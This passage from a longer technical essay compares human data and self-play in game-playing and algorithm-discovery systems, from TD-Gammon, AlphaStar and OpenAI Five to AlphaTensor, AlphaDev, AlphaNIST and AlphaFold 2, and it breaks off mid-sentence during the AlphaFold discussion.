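### Backgammon: Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

A cleaner comparison appeared a quarter of a century earlier. IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro built Neurogammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then tried self-play in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*.

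Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move their checkers around a track, and can send a lone enemy checker back by landing on it. The self-play network estimated the probability $P_t$ that White would win from the position at step $t$. To choose a move, the program scored every legal move and took the one with the best estimate for the side to play. It then adjusted its weights $w$ by *temporal difference* learning, the "TD" in TD-Gammon:

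$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

If White's estimated chances rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, the rule raises the estimates for the earlier positions. Because $\lambda$ was 0.7, the adjustment is smaller for positions further back. The constant $\alpha$ scales every adjustment. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $P_{t+1}$. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the program had no tree search to supply better targets, so until the game ended it used its own next prediction as the target.

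Tesauro did not expect this to work. A backgammon game between random players can last several thousand steps instead of the usual 50 or 60. But the checkers eventually reach home, so every game produces a winner to learn from, and the dice keep leading play into new positions.

For comparison, Tesauro trained networks with the same description of the board on more than 15,000 positions from a database of expert play. The benchmark opponent was Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time, decent intermediate players about 60%, and experts about 75%. Neurogammon and a larger self-play network also used handcrafted features, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance that the opponent will hit a checker. The comparison therefore covers training on expert play and training by self-play, each with and without handcrafted features.

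| Learned from | Raw board only | With handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert play | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% (basis of TD-Gammon) |

The percentages are win rates against Gammontool. Self-play added about 7 or 8 percentage points in each column, and the features added about 6 or 7 in each row, so switching to self-play helped about as much as using Tesauro's knowledge of which features matter. Over 10,000 games, the raw self-play network beat the raw expert-trained one 55% to 45%, and it tied with Neurogammon.

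Some of the gain in the table's bottom row may come from a larger network and more training. The 73% network had 80 internal units and trained on more than 300,000 games, while the largest raw network had 40 units and trained on 200,000.

Self-play again had far more data. Its 200,000 games contained roughly 10 million positions, several hundred times the size of the expert database. Tesauro also attributes the difference in results to playing style. The expert-trained networks had learned the experts' preference for blocking over racing, which leads to complicated positions that the networks were too weak to handle. The self-play networks preferred running and tactics, and learned to handle the positions their own style produced. On this account, even correct advice can hurt a player who is too weak to follow it through.

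Experts can also be wrong. Tesauro notes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that over the previous 20 years experts had dropped many beliefs about backgammon that they once held almost unanimously. This is stronger support for the claim that expert data is unreliable than anything in the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 onwards had Neurogammon's features, although the program is often remembered as having learned from nothing. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three strong human players, two of them former world champions. Version 2.1, which had more training and a short search, lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, one of those former champions. The program's decisions to double the stakes came from a 1970s formula that Tesauro added after training, rather than from self-play.

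### StarCraft II: a case where human data was essential

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from AlphaStar, another DeepMind system. It plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) put the number of possible choices at each step at about $10^{26}$. A game involves thousands of steps.

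AlphaStar used human games in three ways. It started by imitating 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. During reinforcement learning, it was penalised whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. It also received a small reward for following strategies sampled from human games, each summarised by the player's first 20 buildings and units and by what else the player built later.

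The team removed these one at a time. Each rating below is based on 11,000 games, and a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from a warm start | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
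| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The most surprising result is that reinforcement learning from a warm start scored 1,020, only 84 points more than plain imitation. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the score by another 380 points. The program needed human games throughout its training, not only at the start.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. Air units might be better, but to use them the policy must make a long sequence of correct decisions about what to build, then skillfully control units it has never used. Every partial attempt makes it lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. If a plan takes 20 correct choices in a row and random exploration gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will find the whole plan on average once in $10^{20}$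 attempts. Human games give the policy examples of complete plans that already work.

Go is easier than StarCraft to learn from scratch because even two random players produce a final position that the rules can score, so every game has a winner. To win at StarCraft, a player must destroy all the opponent's buildings, which random players would rarely manage. AlphaGo Zero can also use search to examine an unusual move and its consequences before playing it, while AlphaStar doesn't search. The contrast between the two games therefore partly reflects a difference in learning methods.

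To save computing power, the team ran the ablation on one map, with one of StarCraft's three factions, for $10^{10}$ steps. Human data made an enormous difference within that budget, but the result doesn't rule out that self-play might learn the game with more time or a reward for intermediate progress.

Plain self-play had another weakness in StarCraft. Strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its current self may forget how to beat its old versions. In the same simplified tests, plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, close to the best mixture of current and past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The full system used a "league" that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Adding those agents raised the main agent's rating from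 1,540 to 1,824 in the simplified tests.

After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the version that only imitated people was rated above 84%. Human data clearly didn't limit AlphaStar to the level it reached by imitation. It is less clear whether AlphaStar surpassed the best players it imitated. The last stage of imitation used winning games by players rated above 6,200 on the game's own scale, and the final agents for the three factions were rated 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835.

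### OpenAI Five: no human games to imitate, but a detailed reward

The American company OpenAI trained a system to play a comparable video game, Dota 2, without imitating human players. In Dota 2, two teams of five players control "heroes" and try to destroy the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. After ten months, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

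OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. The program won about 99% of the remaining games.

A Dota game lasts around 20,000 steps, so a single reward at the end would give the program very little guidance. Members of the team used their knowledge of the game to write a much more detailed reward. Each hero earned 5 points for winning. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6 points, and destroying the most valuable type of tower earned 4.5. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second in the wrong lane (lanes are the main routes across the map). The program also earned small amounts for gold, experience and health.

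Hand-written scripts, rather than the learned policy, decided which items to buy, in what order to improve each hero's abilities, and how to control the courier that delivers purchases. The program also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

OpenAI Five relied on data from human games in only one place, according to Berner and colleagues. In training, the team varied the shopping lists by inserting random items, drawn according to what people usually buy for each hero. This dependence is very small compared with AlphaStar's, but it concerns the same sort of decision. Both games require long sequences of purchases or construction that random exploration would rarely get right. DeepMind took those sequences from human records, while OpenAI wrote them by hand.

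OpenAI also tested how much the detailed reward mattered. In a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing, the program learned much more slowly but, to the team's surprise, still reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-scripted bot scores 100 on this scale, and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. A later full-scale run with the detailed reward reached about 258. The experiment was too small to show how skilled the program could have become with the simple reward, but the program did much better than the version of AlphaStar trained without human data, which couldn't match a "very easy" bot. One likely reason is that the scripts already handled some of the decisions that are hardest to discover by chance.

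### KataGo: how much computing does knowledge of Go save?

Human knowledge of a game can also reduce the compute needed to train AlphaZero-style programs that already learn well from random play. The best measurements of this effect come from KataGo. Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, removing one component at a time, and estimated how much longer each version would have to train to match the full program.

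KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training without its game-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games sooner. The inputs mark how many empty points surround a group of stones, which areas are permanently safe, and where there is a working *ladder*, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, so it makes sense that including them in the network's inputs saves time.

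Without the extra training targets for the final score and the ownership of each point, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training. Multiplying this by the factor for the other Go-specific technique suggests that the two together cut the training needed by a factor of about 2.6. By the same calculation, four general techniques, including the mixture of fast and full searches, cut it by a factor of about 3.6, and all six cut it by a factor of 9.1. Wu considers the last figure an underestimate because the benefits of several techniques were still growing when the short runs ended.

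These figures are much smaller than KataGo's overall advantage. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* says KataGo's changes improved efficiency by "several orders of magnitude" over programs such as ELF OpenGo, but Wu's own estimate is a factor of about 50, some of which probably comes from differences in infrastructure. The changes also protect KataGo from some known weaknesses of earlier Go networks, but not from the attacks the paper describes.

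A 2.6-fold saving is valuable to a small team but matters less to anyone with thousands of chips. It is also a saving only in Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that Go's long games and chess's need for well-searched positions may call for different ways of dividing computing time.

### Chess engines after AlphaZero

Chess programs now combine self-play with human engineering. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the basis of all modern chess engines. That description fits Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of the volunteer-run Leela Zero.

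That claim is too strong for Stockfish, which dominated the main computer championships in the first half of the 2020s, often with Leela as its closest rival. Stockfish's developers kept the alpha-beta search they had spent years refining. In 2020 they added a small neural network to judge positions, and by 2023 they had removed the hand-written evaluation completely. They have trained later networks largely on data from Leela's self-play games.

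Stockfish no longer relies on people's opinions about what makes a chess position good, and replacing them didn't require a library of grandmaster games. Its search still relies heavily on its developers, who choose the rules for which lines to cut short and which to examine more deeply, and test each change over thousands of games between versions of the program.

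## New results outside board games: matrix multiplication, sorting and robot assembly

DeepMind applied AlphaZero's combination of search and self-generated training data to matrix multiplication in 2022 and to sorting in 2023. Both programs beat the human results that DeepMind compared them with, though people have since beaten some of the programs' results. The number of multiplications in an algorithm is a less noisy measure of progress than the result of a chess match, which depends on the opponent, the hardware and the time limit. A computer can also check whether the algorithm is correct. AlphaNIST, a robot assembly system from 2026, has less in common with AlphaZero than its name suggests.

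### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, $A$ and $B$, combines each row of $A$ with each column of $B$. For instance, the top right entry of the product is $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, for a total of eight.

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, writes out the seven products:

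$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding $m_3$ and $m_5$ gives $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves $c_{12}$. The other entries are $c_{11} = m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7$, $c_{21} = m_2+m_4$ and $c_{22} = m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6$.

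Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions where the school method takes 4, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. It saves work on large matrices because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, and multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by splitting them into quarters ten times takes about 282 million multiplications with Strassen's method and 1.07 billion with the school method. The work for an $N \times N$ matrix grows as about $N^{2.81}$ instead of $N^3$.

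### AlphaTensor: subtracting until nothing is left

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game and built AlphaTensor to play it.

The board is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2×2 matrices it measures 4 × 4 × 4, with one axis for the entries of $A$, one for those of $B$ and one for those of the product $C$. A 1 at position $(a_{11}, b_{12}, c_{12})$ means the product $a_{11}b_{12}$ is one of the terms added to get $c_{12}$. Eight positions hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the school method, and the other 56 hold a 0.

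A single multiplication corresponds to a *rank-one tensor*, written $u \otimes v \otimes w$. The list $u$ gives the amount of each entry of $A$ in the first bracket, $v$ does the same for $B$ and the second bracket, and $w$ gives the entries of $C$ that receive the result. The number at position $(i,j,k)$ is simply $u_i v_j w_k$. An algorithm with $R$ multiplications is a way of writing the whole tensor $T$ as a sum of $R$ such pieces:

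$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

On each turn the player chooses a piece and subtracts it from the board. If the board reaches all zeros, the chosen pieces add up to $T$, which proves that the algorithm is correct for every pair of matrices. The player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves receives an extra penalty, based on an estimate of how many more pieces the leftover tensor could need.

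The game is difficult because a player who always chose the move that cleared the most positions would never find Strassen's algorithm. Strassen's $m_3$, for example, contributes to $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$, so its tensor has four non-zero numbers. Only the one for $a_{11}b_{12}$ in $c_{12}$ matches a 1 on the board. Subtracting the tensor clears that position but makes three others non-zero, which raises the number of non-zero positions from eight to ten. The corresponding school move would have reduced it to seven.

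The number of possible moves is also enormous. For 4×4 matrices, each of $u$, $v$ and $w$ has 16 numbers. If each number can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are $5^{48}$ possible moves, or more than $10^{33}$. That is too many to give each one a probability, as AlphaZero does in Go, so AlphaTensor's network generates a sample of candidate moves and the tree search considers only those. The search also gives more weight to the best predicted results, instead of averaging over possible results as AlphaZero does, because a player without an opponent needs only one excellent game.

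A third change gave AlphaTensor a source of data besides its own games. Breaking a tensor into a small number of pieces is very hard, but the reverse is easy: pick some pieces at random and add them up. This produces a puzzle together with an answer. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million of these *synthetic demonstrations* and trained the network to reproduce the answers while it also learned from its own games. The combination worked much better than either source alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the ones for matrix multiplication. (DeepMind later used a related trick to make geometry theorems.)

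Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaTensor got part of its training from ordinary supervised learning on synthetic demonstrations. But no person wrote the answers, and the training data included no known multiplication algorithm. Human knowledge entered through the design, as people chose the tensor description, the allowed coefficients, and a network suited to the problem's symmetries. They also had the program play each problem in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent versions, because a solution to any one gives a solution to the original.

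Training took a week. AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's algorithm and matched the best known count of 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices, which Julian Laderman had reached in 1976. Its best-known new result is for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, which tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. For ordinary numbers, the largest improvement the team highlighted was for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* that this takes 100 multiplications by the school method, 80 by the best human method, and 76 by AlphaTensor's.

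The team also rewarded the system for finding algorithms that ran fast on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms on the same hardware. They used more additions than Strassen's method, but the additions suited the chip's compiler. An algorithm tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

One of the most durable results began when AlphaTensor found algorithms for multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal) at a few small sizes. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these algorithms, extended it to every size $n$ and proved that the general algorithm works. It takes about $\tfrac12 n^2$ multiplications, half as many as the previous method, and for large $n$ no method can do substantially better.

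### The multiplication records since 2022

AlphaTensor's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications works only modulo 2. Applied to ordinary whole numbers, it would correctly show whether each entry of the product is odd or even, but not what the entry is. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found no algorithm with fewer than Strassen's 49 multiplications, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different algorithms that use 49.

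In 2025 AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, found a method for complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, the first improvement on 49. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to computer programs and keeps the changes that do well on an automatic test. The test needs no human judgement, but the language model learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

People then improved AlphaEvolve's result. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used a symmetry of the problem to convert AlphaEvolve's algorithm, which uses complex numbers, into one that needs only fractions. Their version works in any number system except those like arithmetic modulo 2. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a more accurate version that still uses 48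 multiplications.

AlphaTensor could not have found either algorithm because the team had limited it to whole-number coefficients, and these algorithms need complex numbers or fractions. Although AlphaTensor had no human examples to limit it, this human design choice restricted what it could find. Fawzi and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness in 2022, warning that a fixed list of coefficients might exclude efficient algorithms.

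AlphaTensor could not have improved on the known 23-multiplication algorithm for 3×3 matrices using whole-number coefficients. Tomar (2026) proved in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* that 22 multiplications are not enough modulo 2, where numbers are treated only as odd or even. The same limit applies to algorithms with whole-number coefficients, because they also work modulo 2. The proof eliminates more than 75 million candidate cases, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. Algorithms with fractional coefficients might still need fewer than 23 multiplications.

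| Matrices | Coefficients | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | Modulo 2 or whole numbers | 23 | 23 | 23 is the minimum (proved in 2026) |
| 3×3 | Fractions | 23 | 23 | The minimum is 21, 22 or 23 |
| 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | Still 47 in June 2025 |
| 4×4 | Complex numbers | 49 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) |
| 4×4 | Fractions | 49 | 49 | 48 (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) |

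Many other records have fallen to a method with no learning in it at all. A *flip graph* search starts from a correct algorithm and looks for two multiplications that share a factor. It then rewrites them using the identity

$$u \otimes v \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes w' = u \otimes (v+v') \otimes w + u \otimes v' \otimes (w'-w)$$

Both sides expand to the same expression, so the algorithm stays correct. The search makes these changes at random until two pieces share two factors. It can then merge them into one, which saves a multiplication.

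*Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) used this approach to improve the records for 79 sizes. One of its algorithms multiplies a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 one in 115 steps, and is slightly more efficient than Strassen's method when both are applied repeatedly. Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) combined flip graphs with a way of building large algorithms out of small ones, and improved the records for 207 of the 680 sizes up to 16×16×16. AlphaTensor's 76 is best read as a record for 2022, because the records are changing so quickly.

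Fawzi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, no earlier computational approach could handle the 4×4 problem. The success of flip graphs suggests that AlphaTensor led partly because the other searches available at the time were weak. But flip graphs can start from the best published algorithms, an advantage that AlphaTensor's designers gave up.

None of these small algorithms comes close to the theoretical limit for very large matrices. Applied repeatedly, AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm takes work that grows as $N^{2.778}$, while human theorists had reached about $N^{2.371}$ by 2024, using methods that are impractical to run. In autumn 2026 an AI system at OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the faster method to a theory of tensors that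 Strassen developed, so the advance built on human mathematics. Several mathematicians have reproduced the half of the result that gives the faster method, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version.

The theorem does not settle whether the records for small matrices can be improved. It implies that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $\tfrac12 n^{9/4}$ multiplications or divisions, but for 4×4 matrices this bound is only 12.

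### AlphaDev: sorting three numbers in 17 instructions

Programs that sort long lists usually break them into very short ones, so a computer may sort three, four or five numbers millions of times in a single job. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system built to find shorter programs for sorting these short lists.

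AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, where each instruction tells the processor to do one simple thing, such as copy a number or compare two numbers. The state of the game is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test inputs. Each move adds one instruction. The reward depends on speed and on correctness, which is judged by comparing the program's outputs with properly sorted ones. To reward speed, the team either penalised each extra instruction or measured how long the program took. For programs that sort three numbers, AlphaDev can test every possible ordering, so passing the tests shows that the program works.

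The team used *sorting networks* as the human benchmark. These compare fixed pairs of numbers and swap any pair in the wrong order. Engineers like them because the processor always follows the same steps, with no *branches* (alternative paths through the code).

| Task | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 18 instructions | 17 instructions |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
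| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

AlphaDev saved the instruction in sort 3 by simplifying one step of the standard network for sorting three numbers, A, B and C. The standard network first puts B and C in order, then computes the smallest of all three, min(A, B, C). Once B is no larger than C, the smallest number must be A or B, so AlphaDev's program computes only min(A, B). This simplification is easy to check, but the benchmark program did not use it.

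The program for sorting up to five numbers shows that fewer instructions don't always mean much more speed. It has 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human benchmark. When the team optimised for measured time instead of program length, the best program was only about 6% faster than the human one.

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the fixed-length programs into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's widely used standard C++ library accepted them. The new routines sorted five numbers up to 70% faster than the old library code, and sequences of more than 250,000 about 1.7% faster. The old code had not been changed in more than ten years, so the 70% doesn't measure an improvement over the best human program. For five numbers, the team used a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++. They credit part of the gain to removing branches, which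 sorting networks already did, so AlphaDev's new trick can explain only part of it.

### What a human program is worth to a simple search

The AlphaDev paper compares starting from nothing with starting from a good human solution, which the AlphaGo Zero experiments did not do. The team ran this comparison on a rival method, *stochastic search*, which makes random edits to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. AlphaDev itself always started from nothing, so the experiment can't show whether a human program would have helped or hurt AlphaDev.

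Stochastic search started from an empty program failed to match AlphaDev on any of the three fixed-length sorts and never found a working program for sorting lists of varying length. It tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million.

Once the search started from a known, near-optimal sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on sorts of three, four and five numbers. It did so by random editing, and used less computing power than AlphaDev's trained network and tree search.

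AlphaDev kept its lead on variable-length sorts, which need branches. The random search tended to stay close to the human program it started from, which is the limiting effect of human examples that DeepMind had warned about. But the comparison wasn't quite equal. Timing a program after every edit would have been too slow, so the team had the random search minimise the number of instructions and timed its programs only at the end. AlphaDev had a network that predicted running time, so it could optimise for speed directly and rarely had to measure it.

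Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, replied with a 14-instruction program. It contains a loop, so the processor may run some instructions more than once. But Neri also gave a 15-instruction program with no loops or branches, which looks up each number's final position in a small stored table.

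The most likely explanation is that the brute-force proof covered only programs that followed AlphaDev's rules. The team had limited AlphaDev to some of the processor's instructions and let it read each memory location only once. Neri's 14-instruction program breaks the second rule. As with the limits on AlphaTensor's coefficients, these restrictions made the search manageable but excluded some good answers.

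Neri's third program poses the biggest problem for a paper about faster sorting. It's a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's version took 6% to 29% longer in Neri's tests. Neri claims no credit for the routine, which is so simple that someone has very likely written it before. AlphaDev beat the benchmark its designers chose, but people could write faster code than that benchmark for sorting three numbers.

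### AlphaNIST: robot assembly with a pass-or-fail reward

Sorting and matrix multiplication have exact rules that a computer can apply, but robot assembly is less predictable because parts slip, tilt and jam. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a board of 20 assembly tasks for testing robots, including inserting pegs, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and threading nuts. Some parts are only 4 mm wide.

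In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on all 20 tasks without showing it how to do any of them. The policy earns 1 point when a part comes within a millimetre of its final position, and nothing for partial progress. A small penalty for large or violent movements applies throughout, but it gives no information about how to assemble the parts.

With a reward like this, a robot that moves at random will almost never earn one. AlphaStar had the same problem in StarCraft, and DeepMind solved it with human games. Zhang and colleagues instead stored a large collection of starting positions. In some, the parts lie loose on the table. In others, a part is already in the gripper or partly in place. The policy can therefore learn to push a peg the last few millimetres before it can pick one up.

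Training concentrates on positions of intermediate difficulty. If the policy has recently succeeded from position $i$ in a fraction $p_i$ of attempts, the chance of choosing that position is

$$q_i \propto \varepsilon + \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The square root is largest when $p_i$ is one half and falls to zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps every position in use. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, training uses a position with a 50% success rate about five times as often as one with a 99% success rate.

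The *AlphaNIST* project page describes the collection as starting states, not demonstrations, which is accurate because the stored positions don't include the movements that led to them. But a half-inserted peg provides a good deal of information about how to insert one, so the collection partly serves as a warm start even though it contains no human behaviour. AlphaNIST has no opponent or tree search and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It therefore resembles AlphaGo Zero mainly in its simple reward and lack of demonstrations.

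Zhang and colleagues compared one policy trained on all 20 tasks with 20 policies each trained on one task. They also tried adding small rewards for moving the gripper towards the part and for turning the part the right way.

| Training | Pass-or-fail reward | With rewards for progress |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| Separate policy for each task | 81.4% | 78.3% |

The shared policy did best with the simplest reward. It used about 410 GPU hours, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies. Without progress rewards, separate policies almost never learned to handle the smallest nut, peg and rod, because these are hard to pick up. The shared policy learned to handle all three, presumably by reusing skills from larger parts.

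The poor result for progress rewards is surprising because OpenAI Five had relied on a detailed reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra terms favour different half-solutions for different parts. But they took the size of these rewards from an earlier project without adjusting it, so better-tuned rewards might have done less damage. The gap also shrank with more simulations running in parallel. In a separate evaluation at the largest scale, the pass-or-fail reward reached 97.4% and the version with progress rewards reached 77.4%.

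All of these success rates are averages over the stored starting positions, including those where a part is already in the gripper or partly in place, so they don't measure how often the robot can pick up a loose part and assemble it.

The team also trained policies to assemble several parts in one session, with no reward until every part was in place and no instructions about the order. With ten parts, the policy succeeded 84% of the time, equivalent to about 98% per part. It also learned some sensible behaviors. In one run, it moved a distant USB connector closer, assembled a rod, and then came back to insert the connector.

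Zhang and colleagues showed that a robot can learn these tasks in simulation without human demonstrations. They didn't train a comparable policy on demonstrations, so they can't say whether the robot learns better without them.

The team hasn't tested AlphaNIST on a real robot either. The simulator gives the policy the exact shape and position of every part, whereas a real robot would have to rely on imperfect sensors and cope with delays and with friction that the simulator may get wrong. The team did match the simulated arm's speed and strength to those of a real one. NVIDIA, where most of the team works, also reports that its earlier system IndustReal transferred assembly skills from simulation to real robots, with success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 trials.

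## AlphaFold: supervised learning from measured protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on structures that people had measured. AlphaNIST's robot practised in a simulator, but no simulator of protein folding is accurate and fast enough for that.

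It makes sense to mention AlphaFold and AlphaZero together, because they come from the same laboratory and both did better than the methods people had designed for the same job. They also share some staff. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020. Its many co-authors include David Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who were first authors on the AlphaGo and AlphaStar papers respectively.

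Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), describes both systems as searches. Each learns a model from data or simulation, then uses it to guide a search through an enormous number of possibilities (about $10^{170}$ positions in Go and an estimated $10^{300}$ shapes for a typical protein).

Hassabis's description fits AlphaGo well but AlphaFold 2 badly. AlphaFold 2's network outputs coordinates rather than trying out shapes and keeping the ones that score well. Training compares those coordinates with the right answer, so there is no reward, self-play or trial and error. In DeepMind's slides *AlphaFold 2*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) list among the project's successes that the team built physics and geometry into the network "instead of a search process". The original AlphaFold of 2018 was closer to his description, because it predicted distances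 between amino acids and then adjusted a shape step by step to fit them.

Hassabis also said that a suitable problem for AI needs lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. There was lots of data on proteins, but no simulator as accurate and efficient as the one for Go. In principle, physics could supply a reward, since a protein is thought to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. But Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating even moderate-sized proteins takes too much computing, and that the available models of protein physics aren't accurate enough. Their own results support this, since AlphaFold 2's last step, which adjusts the atoms with a standard physics model, removes impossible overlaps but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

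### Decades of laboratory work

The measurements come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have solved. Solving one structure can take months or years. In X-ray crystallography, researchers must first crystallize the protein. *Folding into greatness*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, recounts that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, once read a paper reporting that crystals took a year to appear.

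According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), the archive held only a few hundred structures until the 1990s. Hassabis said that decades of experiments had made about 170,000 available for AlphaFold. These structures cover only around 100,000 different proteins because laboratories often solve the same protein more than once.

AlphaGo Zero could always play more games to get more training data, but the PDB has recently grown by about 10,000 structures a year. At that rate, adding another 170,000 would take about 17 years. Protein sequences are much easier to get, and AlphaFold 2 uses databases with more than two billion of them.

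### How the design makes up for the shortage

AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's sequence, an alignment of sequences from related proteins, and up to four measured structures of relatives. The alignment helps because a protein's shape affects how its sequence evolves. Suppose position 12 has a large amino acid and position 80 a small one in some species, and the sizes are swapped in others. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one seems to require a matching change in the other. AlphaFold 2 learns to use such patterns partly by filling in entries that the training procedure has hidden in the alignment.

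The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Distances in space obey the triangle inequality: if A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C are at most 10 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The designers therefore made the network update each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of triangles that include that pair. This doesn't force the entries to obey the inequality, but it makes consistent distances easier to learn.

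The last part of the network turns the table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The pieces don't have to stay connected as they move, so the network can adjust all of them at once. The whole network then runs again on its own output to refine the structure.

Training reduces the error between the predicted structure and the measured one. In simplified form, the main error is

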